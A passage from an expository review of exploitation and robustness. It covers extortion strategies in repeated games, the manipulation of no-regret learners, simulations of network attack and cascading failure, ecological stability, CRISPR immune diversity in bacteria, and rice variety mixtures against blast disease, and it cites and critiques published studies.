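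A victim who realises that the extortioner might change her strategy in response to his has what Press and Dyson call a theory of mind. He can instead refuse to cooperate, which lowers his score by 0.91 points a round but hers by 2.73, and hope that she will settle for less. The contest then becomes an ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

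However, refusal works only if the extortioner notices it. If she has "gone to lunch", as Press and Dyson put it, and left her strategy running, refusing lowers the victim's payoff without changing her strategy. A simple system that cannot change may therefore have a bargaining advantage over one that can, even when the adaptive system fully understands the situation.

### Extortion in evolving populations

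Press and Dyson's result is about two players. In a population where successful strategies spread, extortioners meet each other more often as they become common, and they do badly together. An extortioner never cooperates after both players have defected, so two of them end up defecting every round and earning 1 point each.

Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, studied a related strategy that holds any opponent's average payoff at exactly 2. They matched it against Pavlov, which repeats its last move after earning 3 or 5 points and switches after earning 0 or 1. The controlling strategy gets about 2.45 points a round to Pavlov's 2, so it wins every long match. But two Pavlov players get 3 points each a round, while two controlling players get only 2. When strategies spread according to their average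 payoffs, Pavlov drove the controlling strategy to extinction from every starting mix Adami and Hintze tried.

A controlling player could avoid this problem by recognising its own kind and cooperating with them. Adami and Hintze calculated that such a strategy would take over a population of constant defectors if it started with more than 20% of the population. If the defectors could also recognise and cooperate with one another, the threshold would rise to 69%. Adami and Hintze expect any advantage from recognition to be short-lived, since opponents can evolve to imitate the signal used for recognition.

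In simulations by Hilbe and colleagues, evolution favoured extortion only in very small populations (no more than about ten players), where outscoring an opponent matters more than earning a high total. In larger populations, extortion was a step towards cooperation. Extortioners and constant defectors earn the same against each other, so extortioners can spread among defectors by chance, and once they are common, others earn more by cooperating. When Hilbe, Nowak and Traulsen (2013), in *Adaptive Dynamics of Extortion and Compliance*, removed extortioners from their simulations, average payoffs fell at every population size.

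Strategies that last are often generous. A generous player bears more than half of any shortfall from mutual cooperation, so never earns more than their partner. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, the evolution of zero-determinant strategies*, found that evolving populations spend disproportionate time near generous strategies.

Extortion regains its advantage when the two sides belong to separate populations, such as animals and the microbes living inside them, because extortioners then never meet each other. In the model by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, neither side could extort the other if both evolved at the same speed. If the microbes evolved faster, they gained at first, but the hosts eventually adopted extortion and took more than 90% of the surplus. The hosts had to evolve slowly for this to happen. Once the microbes always cooperated, a host that changed quickly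 would have switched to constant defection for an immediate gain, and the microbes would then have had no reason to keep cooperating. This is the strongest theoretical case against equating fast adaptation with safety, though it is a simulation with only two populations and one game.

Richer forms of adaptation do much better. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) ran a tournament among 204 strategies, including several trained by computer to maximise their total score.

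| Strategy | Rank by score | Points per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best trained strategy | 1 | 2.94 | 23% | 9% |
| Tit for tat | 69 | 2.64 | 0% | 16% |
| Pavlov | 88 | 2.62 | 10% | 12% |
| Extortion with factor 3 | 202 | 1.81 | 86% | 69% |
| Always defect | 203 | 1.81 | 93% | 80% |

The extortioner beat most of its opponents but still finished near the bottom, because it spent over two-thirds of its rounds in mutual defection. The top strategies cooperated with one another but behaved extortionately towards some of the weaker ones. Adjusting to different opponents therefore helped them both resist exploitation and exploit others. However, rankings depend on which strategies take part. Glynatsi, Knight and Harper (2024), in *Properties of winning Iterated Prisoner’s Dilemma strategies*, ran thousands of tournaments with 195 strategies and found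 none that did well across diverse settings.

### Experiments with people

The evolutionary results explain why extortion might not spread, but they do not help someone who is already facing an extortioner. Several laboratory experiments tested how people respond to extortion.

For *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014) recruited 60 people from a first-year biology course in Germany. Each played 60 rounds for money against a computer program, without knowing that the opponent was a program or how long the game would last. Thirty faced a generous program, and thirty faced one of two extortionate programs, the harsher of which had an extortion factor of 3.

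The extortionate programs earned more than the people they played, as the theory predicts. However, people cooperated in 34.2% of rounds against extortionate programs, compared with 67.7% against generous ones, so the generous programs earned over 18% more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the people facing extortion refused to cooperate at all, compared with one in thirty of those facing generosity. Against the harsher extortionate program, a person who cooperated 10% less lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program 2.9 cents.

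One explanation is that 60 rounds were too few for people to discover that cooperating would earn them more. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski doubted this, because the generous programs were just as complicated and offered similar financial incentives to cooperate, yet people cooperated with them far more. More than half of the participants said afterwards that concern for equality had affected their decisions.

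In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) tested both explanations with 256 students, 32 in each group. They used the harsher extortionate program and the more generous of the two generous ones, and varied the length of the game and whether students knew they were playing a computer.

| | Students did not know | Students knew |
|---|---|---|
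| 60 rounds | Generosity earned more | No clear difference |
| 500 rounds | Generosity earned more, by a wider margin | Extortion earned 30% more |

In the long game with a known machine, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous program 2.26. Students cooperated with the two programs about equally often, so the extortionate program scored higher by taking a larger share of the points. Students' cooperation with it rose from 56% in the first 100 rounds to 76% in the last 100. Over the final 60 rounds it averaged 3.13 points, more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation but well below the theoretical maximum of 3.73.

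Extra time therefore helped the extortioner only when students knew it was a machine. The program's moves are partly random, so students need many rounds to notice that cooperating earns them more. Wang and colleagues suggest that people are also less likely to demand fairness from a machine. Students may also have seen no point in punishing a program that wouldn't change. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because students were told that their opponent was a computer but not whether its strategy was fixed.

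People can also act as extortioners. In *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain*, Becks and Milinski (2019) had people play each other for 49 rounds. In some pairs, one or both players could win an extra €10 by finishing at least 10% ahead. Players cooperated in 55% of rounds without the bonus and 35% with it, while mutual defection rose from 24% to about 45%.

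The players who looked extortionate did not give way when their partners punished them. They earned less from the game itself than generous-looking players in the groups without a bonus, but the €10 bonus for winning more than made up the difference. The bonus thus removed the main weakness of extortion, that it wins matches but earns little. The evidence that these players used extortion is indirect, because Becks and Milinski selected them afterwards and inferred their strategies from their choices.

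Unequal power can have a similar effect. *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* reports that 13 players in a stronger position who behaved extortionately earned 27.1 cents on average, while their partners earned 16.1 cents. The 16 stronger players who did not behave this way averaged 22.1 cents. D’Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021), in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*, found that people often attempt extortion but succeed only in games where it forms part of a Nash equilibrium. In other games, their attempts made cooperation break down.

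These experiments disagree less than their titles imply. People resist extortion when they think they are playing against another person, even when resisting lowers their own earnings, so extortion is unprofitable unless something outside the game rewards it. They resist much less once they know the opponent is a machine and have had time to learn which choices earn the most. All of the experiments used small stakes and lasted at most 500 rounds, so they provide little evidence about how long people would keep resisting if it cost them a great deal.

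### Larger and smaller automata

Press and Dyson proved that a longer memory gives a player no advantage against a single opponent who remembers only one round. For any strategy that uses more history, some strategy that uses only the last round would produce the same scores.

More memory can help against several opponents. *Using a theory of mind to find best responses to memory-one strategies* (Glynatsi and Knight, 2020) compares the best strategy that remembers one round with a trained strategy that also uses the opponent's first two moves. In 152 trials, each with two randomly chosen opponents, the trained strategy never did worse and often did better, presumably because the opening moves help identify the opponent.

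In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, Ben-Porath (1993) studied zero-sum games between finite automata of different sizes. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states and fixed rules for choosing its next move and next state. He proved that as both automata grow, the larger one's advantage disappears unless its number of states grows exponentially with the number in the smaller one.

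Suppose an attacker wins a round by guessing which of two moves a defender will make. A defender with 20 states can choose a cycle of 20 moves at random and repeat it forever. There are about a million possible cycles, so an attacker that records all 20 moves before using them needs over a million states. If the defender has 40 states, the attacker needs over a trillion.

This makes small systems look safer than they usually are. Counting states makes a machine seem larger than it is, since a computer needs only 20 bits of memory to have a million of them. The defence also depends on keeping the choice of cycle secret. An attacker who already knows the cycle needs just 20 states to guess every move correctly. This defender can be exploited because it repeats the same behaviour long enough for someone to learn it. Its small size matters mainly because it shortens the cycle.

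### Learners with no regret

A defender who keeps learning avoids repeating a fixed cycle, but the learning can still follow a pattern. Computer scientists often judge a learning algorithm by its regret, which is how much more it would have earned by playing the best single move in every round against the moves the opponent actually made. A no-regret algorithm brings the regret per round towards zero as the game gets longer.

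Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, proved that this guarantee does not prevent exploitation. Many common no-regret algorithms choose whichever move has the best record so far, with some randomness added. In some games, an attacker can profit by first building up a misleading record. The following game shows how, with the attacker's payoff listed first and the learner's second.

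| | Learner plays left | Learner plays middle | Learner plays right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker plays up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Attacker plays down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

An attacker who announced a fixed mix of moves in advance could not average more than 0. The learner has reason to play right only if the attacker plays up at least half the time, and the attacker then loses at least as much as it gains, on average, when the learner plays right.

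Suppose the attacker plays up for 500 rounds and then down for 500. Ignoring the randomness, the learner starts with left, which builds up a record of 50 points. After the switch, left's record falls to zero within 50 rounds, and right takes the lead with a record of zero. Middle would now earn the learner 1 point a round, but its record was −500 at the switch and catches up only at the end. The learner therefore plays right for about 450 rounds, and the attacker wins about 900 points, or 0.9 a round.

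The learner finishes with 0 points, and no single move would have done better over the whole game, so it has no regret. But it would have gained 450 points if it had played middle every time it played right. Algorithms with no swap regret meet a stricter standard that rules out this kind of mistake. Deng, Schneider and Sivan proved that against such a learner, no opponent can average more in the long run than it would by committing to a fixed mix of moves and letting the learner respond as well as it can.

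Even with that protection, the opponent keeps any advantage that comes from committing first. In each round of the prisoner's dilemma, defecting earns more whatever the other player does, so any no-regret learner ends up defecting almost all the time. An extortioner gets no surplus from such a learner, but the learner also earns only about 1 point a round against a tit-for-tat player, when it could have earned 3 by cooperating.

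## Computer simulations of networks under failure, attack and cheating

Extortion is less successful in a large population than in a single match, which partly supports the claim that networks of many parts resist simple exploitative strategies. Researchers have tested that claim more widely by simulating networks and then removing parts, letting failures spread, or adding cheats. A network here is a set of nodes, such as computers or species, joined by links. In these simulations, extra parts and links protect a network against some kinds of trouble and expose it to others.

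### Random failure and targeted attack

The best-known experiment, in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000), compares two networks, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links, an average of four links per node. In the first, nodes are joined at random, so most have close to four links. In the second, nodes were added one at a time and tended to link to nodes that already had many links. This produces a scale-free network, in which the share of nodes with k links falls as a power of k, here roughly as 1/k³. Most nodes have only a few links, while a small number of hubs have very many.

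Albert and colleagues then removed nodes, either at random to imitate failure or from most to least linked to imitate attack. They measured the average number of steps between two nodes and how many nodes remained in the largest connected cluster.

When 5% of the scale-free network's nodes failed at random, the average distance between nodes did not change, but removing the best-connected 5% doubled it. Random failures shrank the largest cluster slowly, by detaching one node at a time, whereas attacks on the best-connected nodes broke the network into small pieces once about 18% of nodes had been removed. In the random network, the order of removal made little difference to the average distance.

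Hubs explain both results. In a scale-free network of this size, only a few dozen nodes have 40 or more links. Randomly removing 5% of nodes usually removes one or two of these hubs, whereas attacking the best-connected 5% removes all of them. Albert and colleagues also drew 130-node versions of both networks. The five best-connected nodes linked directly to over 60% of the nodes in the scale-free version, but only 27% in the random one.

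Albert and colleagues report that the random network broke up after losing about 28% of its nodes, and that it behaved similarly under failure and attack. The 28% figure is hard to accept for random failure. In theory, a large random network keeps a large connected cluster as long as its surviving nodes average more than one link each, so a network that starts with four links per node should survive the random loss of nearly 75% of its nodes. The scale-free network's advantage under random failure is therefore probably smaller than the experiment suggests, although it remains vulnerable to attack.

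Albert and colleagues repeated the test on maps of real networks. On a map of the Internet with 6,209 nodes, each representing a network under one administration, removing 2.5% of the nodes at random had no effect on the average distance between nodes. Removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled that distance, and removing about 3% broke the network into disconnected pieces. A sample of 325,729 web pages broke up when the best-connected 6.7% were removed. A later review, *Statistical mechanics of complex networks*, gives thresholds for food webs of about 95% when species are lost at random and 20% when the best-connected species are lost first.

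### Whether real networks have critical hubs

A node's number of links does not determine its place in a network. *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet* (Doyle, Alderson and colleagues, 2005) illustrates this with several small networks that have exactly the same numbers of links per node. In one, the best-connected nodes are joined to each other at the centre. Another is modelled on Abilene, a US academic network whose core was a set of routers in 11 cities joined by fast long-distance links. In this model, the best-connected nodes are at the edge, where each serves many local users.

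The second layout reflects a hardware limit. Because a router can handle only so much traffic, engineers can give it either a few fast links or many slow ones. The core needs fast links, so each router there has only a few.

With the same equipment, the Abilene-like network carried over 100 times as much traffic as the network with central hubs. Doyle and colleagues then removed the most damaging routers one by one. The network with central hubs soon lost its already small capacity, while the Abilene-like network, even after substantial damage, carried more traffic than the other did intact. A random process would almost never produce the Abilene-like layout, so simulations that grow networks by chance leave out well-designed networks.

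Doyle and colleagues' objection concerns routers, but Albert and colleagues tested a map of whole administrative networks, so the objection does not directly refute Albert and colleagues' calculation. However, *Uncovering the Dependence of Cascading Failures on Network Topology* compares three Internet maps of administrative networks with artificial networks that share some of their features. It also concludes that the number of links per node is not enough to tell how robust a network is.

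According to Doyle and colleagues, the Internet's real weakness is that attackers can take over its components. The Internet can route around a component that stops working, but it copes much less well with one that keeps working for an attacker, as in worms and denial-of-service attacks, which exploit the same mechanisms that make the network robust. A simulation in which attackers can only delete nodes cannot show this weakness.

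Strictly scale-free networks also seem to be uncommon. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested 928 datasets on biological, social, technological and other networks. Only 4% met their strictest standard for a scale-free network, and 49% met none of their standards. In 88% of cases, a log-normal distribution, which can also produce large hubs, fitted at least as well as a power law. Results varied by field, and in the study's 2018 preprint they found strong evidence of scale-free structure in about half of one large collection of Internet maps but in no social network.

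Other researchers dispute the test. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) argues that the limited size of real networks can hide a power law, and reports that many networks follow the expected pattern once the analysis allows for size. Holme (2019), in *Rare and everywhere*, thinks the two sides use "scale-free" differently, one to describe finite networks as they are and the other to describe what a network would approach if it grew forever.

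A network's tolerance to attack depends less on the exact shape of its degree distribution than on whether a few nodes hold it together, so log-normal networks could have the same weakness. However, Broido and Clauset also found that an exponential distribution, which makes very large hubs extremely unlikely, fitted better than a power law in 41% of cases and worse in 33%, so researchers need to examine a network before assuming it has critical hubs.

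### Complexity and stability

Removing nodes tests whether a network stays connected. Ecologists have also asked whether a community with many species returns to normal after a small disturbance. In 1970, Gardner and Ashby, the cyberneticist behind the law of requisite variety, simulated small random networks and found that they abruptly became unstable as the number of links rose. Two years later, the ecologist Robert May gave a general rule in *Will a Large Complex System be Stable?*

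May considered S species whose numbers are in equilibrium. Each species, left alone, recovers from a disturbance at a rate of 1. Any species affects any other with probability C, called the connectance. The effects are random and average zero, and their typical strength (the standard deviation) is σ. If S is large, the community is almost certainly stable when

σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly unstable when the left side is above 1.

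SC is the average number of other species that affect each species. These random effects partly cancel, so their combined strength grows with the square root of SC. Once that strength exceeds the rate at which a species recovers by itself, small disturbances grow.

Suppose that the interaction strength is 0.3 and the connectance is 0.1. With 100 species, about 10 others affect each species, and the left side is 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, so the community is just stable. With 200 species, it is 0.3 × √20, or 1.34, and the community is unstable. The largest stable community at these values has 111 species. A community of 200 could still be stable if its interaction strength were below about 0.22.

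May's result counts against the idea that complexity alone protects a system, but it assumes that species affect one another at random. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2012) calculates how May's rule changes when pairs of species have recognisable relationships. If interaction strengths follow a normal distribution, the left side of the rule shrinks to about 36% of its value under random interactions when every interacting pair is a predator and its prey, and grows to about 164% when half the pairs compete and half help each other.

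| Type of interaction | 100 species | 200 species |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.95, stable | 1.34, unstable |
| Predator and prey | 0.34, stable | 0.49, stable |
| Half competition, half mutual help | 1.55, unstable | 2.20, unstable |

Predators stabilise a community because when a prey species becomes more common, its predators multiply and reduce it again. Competition destabilises a community because a species that becomes more common suppresses its competitor, which then limits its growth less. With the interaction strengths and connectance used here, a community of predators and prey stays stable up to about 840 species.

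Realistic structure can also make a network less stable. Allesina and Tang proved that predator–prey communities are less likely to be stable if they have the layout of real food webs or a large majority of weak interactions.

All of these results concern small disturbances near an equilibrium. The spruce budworm and its forest persist through enormous swings, so an unstable community can keep its species. May's rule also doesn't predict whether a new species can invade, a question ecologists can study in real communities.

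### Failures that spread

In May's model, each species responds to the others, but the loss of one doesn't necessarily cause the loss of another. Many human networks depend on each other more strictly. For example, power stations need computers to control them, and those computers need electricity.

Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2009), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*, modelled two networks in which each node depends on one node in the other. If some nodes in the first network fail, their partners in the second fail too, which cuts other nodes off from the second network's main cluster. These isolated nodes also fail, along with their partners in the first network, which may then lose more nodes. The process repeats until no more nodes fail or none are left.

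A single random network keeps a large working cluster if its nodes average more than one link each, but nodes in the two networks must average about 2.46. If the average is four links per node, the two networks collapse after one of them randomly loses about 39% of its nodes, while a single network collapses after losing 75%.

The pair also collapses suddenly. As a single network approaches its limit, its largest cluster shrinks gradually towards nothing. The pair still has about 31% of its nodes working just before the limit, and almost none just after it. Monitoring only the share of working nodes would therefore give little warning.

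Hubs help a single network survive random failures, but they weaken a pair of networks that depend on each other. Each node is matched at random with one in the other network, so a hub may depend on a poorly connected node and fail with it. For the same total number of links, a network with large hubs also has more poorly connected nodes, which are easily cut off. Buldyrev and colleagues ran simulations with an average of four links per node and confirmed that the pair withstood fewer random failures when the links were spread more unevenly across nodes.

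The model is harsh because every node depends completely on one partner and has no backup. A real power station may keep running for some time without its control computer. The 39% therefore applies to fully dependent networks, and a system with batteries, manual controls or several suppliers should do better.

*Cascades of Failure and Extinction in Evolving Complex Systems* (Ormerod and Colbaugh, 2006) models agents that benefit from forming links, whereas nodes in the model by Buldyrev and colleagues gain nothing from depending on the other network. Each of the 100 agents has a fitness between 0 and 1. An alliance raises the fitness of both partners, but fitter agents gain less. In every round, a shock hits part of the population and kills any agent whose fitness is below the size of the shock. Alliances also pass some of the damage to partners that the shock did not hit directly.

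Ormerod and Colbaugh compared agents without alliances to agents that had a 30% chance of forming an alliance with any given agent in each round. They used three patterns of shocks and ran each simulation 100 times for 1,000 rounds.

| Size of shocks | Extinction events that killed under 10% of agents | Extinction events that killed over 90% |
|---|---|---|
| All sizes equally likely | 24.8% without alliances, 72.5% with | 0.98% without, 2.74% with |
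| Mostly medium | 13.8% without, 71.1% with | 0.03% without, 0.73% with |
| Mostly small | 46.3% without, 91.5% with | 0.01% without, 0.18% with |

Alliances brought average fitness close to its maximum and made most extinction events small, but they made near-total collapses a larger share of those events. An agent that judged alliances by its usual experience would keep forming them. Banks that lend to one another can face a similar choice. The percentages are shares of all extinction events, so they would overstate the rise in the number of collapses if alliances also made extinction events less frequent. The results also depend on the assumption that each additional alliance adds less than the last, and Ormerod and Colbaugh say the pattern might change without it.

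They also tested whether differences among the agents helped, and found that in this model variety protected agents only while they had few alliances. When alliances were few or absent, near-total extinctions were much more common if all agents started with the same fitness than if their fitness varied, which is the usual weakness of a monoculture. The difference soon faded as alliances multiplied. With a 5% chance of an alliance per round, uniform and varied populations suffered almost the same pattern of extinctions.

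### Cheating on a network

Cheats can exploit a network without breaking it. Suppose each player either gives up c for each neighbour to provide that neighbour with a benefit b, or gives up nothing and takes whatever its neighbours provide. In a population where everyone meets everyone else equally often, cheats always do better than cooperators, and cooperation dies out.

On a network, cooperators can benefit from being next to one another. In *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs and social networks* (2006), Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues found that selection favours cooperation if

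b/c > k

where k is the number of neighbours each player has. "Favours" means that a single cooperator among cheats has a better chance of eventually taking over the population than it would if payoffs made no difference.

In their model, a random player dies and its neighbours compete to fill the place with a copy of themselves, with higher payoffs improving their chances. Copies appear next to the original, so players tend to resemble their neighbours. A cooperator competing for the empty place therefore has on average one more cooperating neighbour than a competing cheat does. It receives an extra b but loses kc, so it has the advantage when b is greater than kc.

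If everyone has four neighbours and a cooperator loses 1 point for each neighbour it helps, it loses 4 points in total. Cooperation can spread if each neighbour helped gains 5 points, because the extra cooperating neighbour more than makes up for this loss, but not if the gain is only 3. With ten neighbours each, the gain has to exceed 10 points, so adding links makes cooperation harder to sustain. Cooperators in this model have no memory, never punish anyone and follow a rule as simple as the cheats', but their position among other cooperators protects them.

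The result holds under fairly narrow conditions. The population must be much larger than k, payoffs must have only a small effect on who reproduces, and the mathematics assumes that everyone has the same number of neighbours. The order of events also matters. If a player is first chosen to reproduce, according to payoff, and its copy then replaces a random neighbour, selection never favours cooperation, however large the benefit, because cooperators help the neighbours they are competing with. If players instead compare themselves with their neighbours and imitate the successful ones, b/c has to exceed k + 2. To apply the rule to a real group, a researcher would need to know how its members copy or replace each other, which is rarely obvious.

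Santos and Pacheco showed in 2005 that hubs in scale-free networks can help cooperation further when players copy whoever has the highest total payoff. Suppose a hub has 20 neighbours, and each act of cooperation gives the other player 2 points and takes 1 from the cooperator. If the hub and all its neighbours cooperate, the hub earns 20 points. Most of its neighbours can't earn that much, so they have reason to keep copying it. A hub that cheats while its neighbours cooperate earns 40 points at first, but its success encourages them to cheat too, and once they all do, the hub earns nothing.

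This advantage depends on players comparing their total payoffs. If they compare their average payoff per game instead, a hub no longer looks successful merely because it plays more games. Shen, Gao and colleagues (2022) mention earlier work in which scale-free networks could hinder cooperation when players used averages (*The evolutionary extortion game of multiple groups in hypernetworks*).

Shen and colleagues' own simulation has 2,000 players in groups of three, with a few players, the hubs, belonging to many groups. Players start evenly split between cooperators, cheats and extortioners, and tend to copy neighbours with higher total payoffs. With a benefit of 2 and a cost of 1, cheats became the most common type, but a substantial share of players still cooperated. Cooperation survived even though everyone had at least two opponents, so the benefit-to-cost ratio never exceeded the number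 of opponents. This is presumably because payoffs affect copying more strongly in this model and because it includes hubs and extortioners. Larger benefits turned some cooperators into cheats and extortioners, and smaller groups favoured cooperation.

These models support a limited version of the claim about networks. A network can stop cheats from taking over completely when players mostly deal with a few neighbours and copy nearby players. It does not stop cheats from exploiting cooperators, and in Shen and colleagues' simulation cheats outnumbered cooperators.

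### The attacker's rule

In every simulation, the modeller decides what the adversary can do. In Albert and colleagues' experiment, the attacker deletes the nodes with the most links first. This requires a complete map of the network, which real attackers may not have, so the simulation may make an attack look easier than it is.

Removing the best-connected nodes first can also understate the damage an attack could do, because those nodes aren't always the most important. A node with few links may be the only bridge between two large clusters. Finding the smallest set of nodes whose loss breaks up a large network is too hard to do exactly, so researchers use approximate methods. *Robustness and resilience of complex networks* (2024), a review of the field, compares the leading methods and finds that they suit different practical problems.

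The choice of simulated attack can change which networks look safe. If the number of links at each node is fixed, scale-free networks withstand attacks on hubs best when nodes with similar numbers of links tend to connect to each other. Researchers call such networks onion-like because the nodes can be drawn in rings, with the hubs in the middle. But *Onion-like networks are both robust and resilient* notes that attacks that persistently destroy loops do more damage than attacks on hubs. Loops give traffic a second route when the first is cut. One way of growing onion-like networks now deliberately adds loops, a defence that was developed only because somebody had tried a different attack.

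Most of these simulated networks also cannot respond to damage. In Albert and colleagues' experiment, nobody repairs a node or adds a link, so the results cannot show whether adaptation would close the gap. Doyle and colleagues do let traffic reroute after each loss. Simulated cheats are limited too, since they copy successful neighbours but never plan ahead, form secret alliances or pretend to cooperate.

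## Controlled experiments with microbes, crops and RNA

Viruses, fungi and other living exploiters can evolve unforeseen ways around a defence, so experiments with them are a harder test than simulations. Microbes are especially convenient because they go through many generations in a few days. A researcher can set up dozens of populations that differ only in their diversity and add the same exploiter to each.

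### Bacteria that store pieces of viral DNA

Many bacteria have an adaptive immune system called CRISPR. Hille and Charpentier (2016), in *CRISPR-Cas*, describe how a bacterium inserts short pieces of an invading virus's DNA, called spacers, into its own DNA. It then makes small RNA copies of the spacers. When a copy matches the DNA of a new invader, the bacterium's defensive proteins cut that DNA. The bacterium's descendants inherit the spacers.

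A virus can escape a CRISPR spacer through a single mutation in the matching stretch of its DNA. In *The diversity-generating benefits of a prokaryotic adaptive immune system*, van Houte, Ekroth and colleagues (2016) infected the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* with a virus, which nonetheless died out within five days. When they repeated the experiment with bacteria whose CRISPR system they had disabled, the bacteria became resistant by changing their cell surface instead, and the virus was still present in all six populations when the experiment ended after 30 days.

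Van Houte and colleagues suspected that CRISPR worked so well because different bacteria store different pieces of the same virus, so one infection leaves a population with many types of immunity. To test this, they isolated 48 immune types and grew each one as a monoculture and in equal mixtures of 6, 12, 24 or 48 types. Every type appeared equally often at each level of diversity. They then mixed each population in equal parts with a competitor that had surface resistance, added a billion virus particles and followed the cultures for three days.

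The virus stayed abundant in 44 of the 48 monocultures but quickly died out in every mixture of 48. Viruses that could overcome the bacteria's immunity appeared in 43 monocultures within two days, but in none of the mixtures of 24 or 48. The monocultures declined relative to the competitor, while the mixtures increased.

A mixture is much harder for a virus to overcome because each escape mutation works against only one type of cell. Suppose a particular escape mutation arises once in every ten million copies of the virus. Among a billion viruses, about 100 will have it. In a monoculture, those 100 can infect any CRISPR-immune cell and multiply, but in a mixture of 48 types they can infect only one such cell in 48, and the other cells destroy them. A virus that could infect two types would need two particular mutations, which would arise together once in 100 trillion copies. When van Houte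 and colleagues exposed the full mixture to viruses that could already infect one type, these viruses did better than their ancestors but still declined.

A mixture might also do well just because it is more likely to include one outstanding type. Five of the 48 types never lost to an escape virus, and three of those five had more than one spacer against the virus. Van Houte and colleagues therefore compared each mixture with the best of its members grown alone. The mixtures still had a growth advantage of about 50%, so the combination itself helped.

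The monocultures adapted by acquiring new spacers as escape viruses appeared, but this rarely eliminated the virus within three days. In the first experiment, the bacteria started out alike and developed enough variety to eliminate the virus in five days, although they faced a far smaller initial dose. Adaptation can therefore work by producing diversity, if it has time to do so before the exploiter takes over.

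Although the 48 types have different spacers, they all use the same defensive machinery, and some viruses carry a gene that disables it. When van Houte and colleagues gave their virus such a gene, the virus persisted whether the population had one type of immunity or 48.

The main result also held in *Streptococcus thermophilus*, a bacterium with a different CRISPR system. Van Houte and colleagues grew 44 immune types of this species and found no escape viruses in any of 28 mixed populations. But when this species evolves alongside its virus, it develops less diversity, and the virus lasts longer. *Epidemiological and evolutionary consequences of different types of CRISPR-Cas systems* reports simulations in which the virus usually dies out only if spacer diversity passes a critical level.

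Natural populations can have this kind of diversity too. *CRISPR Associated Diversity within a Population of Sulfolobus islandicus* reports that different strains of a microbe in one population had independently acquired spacers that apparently matched the same virus. Even so, *Dynamics of immune memory and learning in bacterial communities* notes that bacteria and viruses coexist in nature for extremely long periods. A virus probably goes extinct much more easily in a flask, where it is the only virus and has nowhere else to go, than in a lake or a gut, where new viruses can keep arriving.

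### Rice planted in mixtures

Epidemics have devastated uniform crops, but we cannot tell from past epidemics alone how much uniformity contributed. Zhu Youyong and his colleagues directly tested the effect of uniformity on rice blast, a fungal disease, in Yunnan, south-west China. Their chapter in Mew, Borromeo and Hardy (2001), *Exploiting Biodiversity for Sustainable Pest Management*, describes trials with glutinous rice, which is highly susceptible, and hybrid rice, which is fairly resistant.

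The first layout placed different varieties in neighbouring fields of about 0.07 hectares each, but the susceptible varieties still had severe blast. Farmers in another village switched to a design that some local growers had used since about 1983, with a row of glutinous rice between every four rows of hybrid rice, and the disease fell sharply. Evidently, mixing varieties between fields but not within them was too coarse to protect the susceptible plants.

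In 1998, farmers planted such mixtures on all 812 hectares of rice in five townships. At each of 15 sites, the researchers divided a field into three plots, one with the mixture, one with only glutinous rice and one with only hybrid rice. They measured the severity of blast as the percentage of grain-head branches that the fungus had killed. In the mixture, blast was 94% to 99% less severe on the glutinous rice and 1% to 25% less severe on the hybrid rice than when each was grown alone.

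The trial grew to 3,342 hectares in ten townships the next year. The glutinous rice benefited about as much as before, and blast on the hybrid rice was 59% less severe on average. Rice Today, a magazine of the International Rice Research Institute, which took part in the trials, reports an overall reduction in blast of 94%. By 2000, farmers were planting mixtures on 42,500 hectares.

The result held across two seasons and several pairs of varieties, which is strong evidence that mixing reduced the disease, but weaker evidence about why. In the mixture, the glutinous plants were far apart, with resistant plants between them, so most of the spores from a sick plant would have landed where they could do little harm. The glutinous rice was also taller than the hybrid, which may have kept its grain heads drier, and blast thrives in wet conditions. The trial had no plot of widely spaced glutinous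 rows with nothing between them, which would have helped to separate the effect of spacing from that of the resistant neighbours. Zhu and his colleagues were still investigating the mechanism when they wrote the chapter.

They also found that the mixtures yielded 0.8 to 0.9 tonnes more rice per hectare than hybrid rice alone. Some of that gain came from having more plants in the field rather than less disease, because the farmers kept the usual number of hybrid rows and added the glutinous rows between them.

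The rice mixture in the Yunnan trials may have worked partly because the blast fungus was specialised. *Pathogen effectors and plant immunity determine specialization of the blast fungus* suggests that the two kinds of rice were exposed to different blast populations, each poorly suited to the other's host. A fungus that could attack both kinds might overcome the mixture, much as the virus with the disabling gene overcame the mixed bacteria. *The variety mixture strategy assessed in a G × G experiment*, which tested blast strains on different rice varieties, reports that researchers have yet to test whether such a generalist would evolve.

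Zhu and his colleagues expected the fungus to adapt eventually and were testing 20 more varieties for use in new mixtures. Niigata Prefecture in Japan has gone further by monitoring which strains of the fungus are present and adjusting its seed mixture accordingly. In 2005, farmers there planted 94,000 hectares with a mixture of closely related lines of the popular variety Koshihikari that differ in their resistance to blast, according to *Long-term blast control in high eating quality rice using multilines* (Ishikawa, Kuroda and colleagues, 2022). Ishikawa and colleagues describe the programme as effective, but because it combines diversity with adaptation, its success does not show how much either would achieve alone.

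Mixtures of varieties have had some success against wheat blast, a related disease that reached Bangladesh in 2016. Krupnik, Harun-Or-Rashid and colleagues (2024), in *Mix and manage*, report that mixtures there can maintain yields even when the disease is severe.

### Invaders in soil

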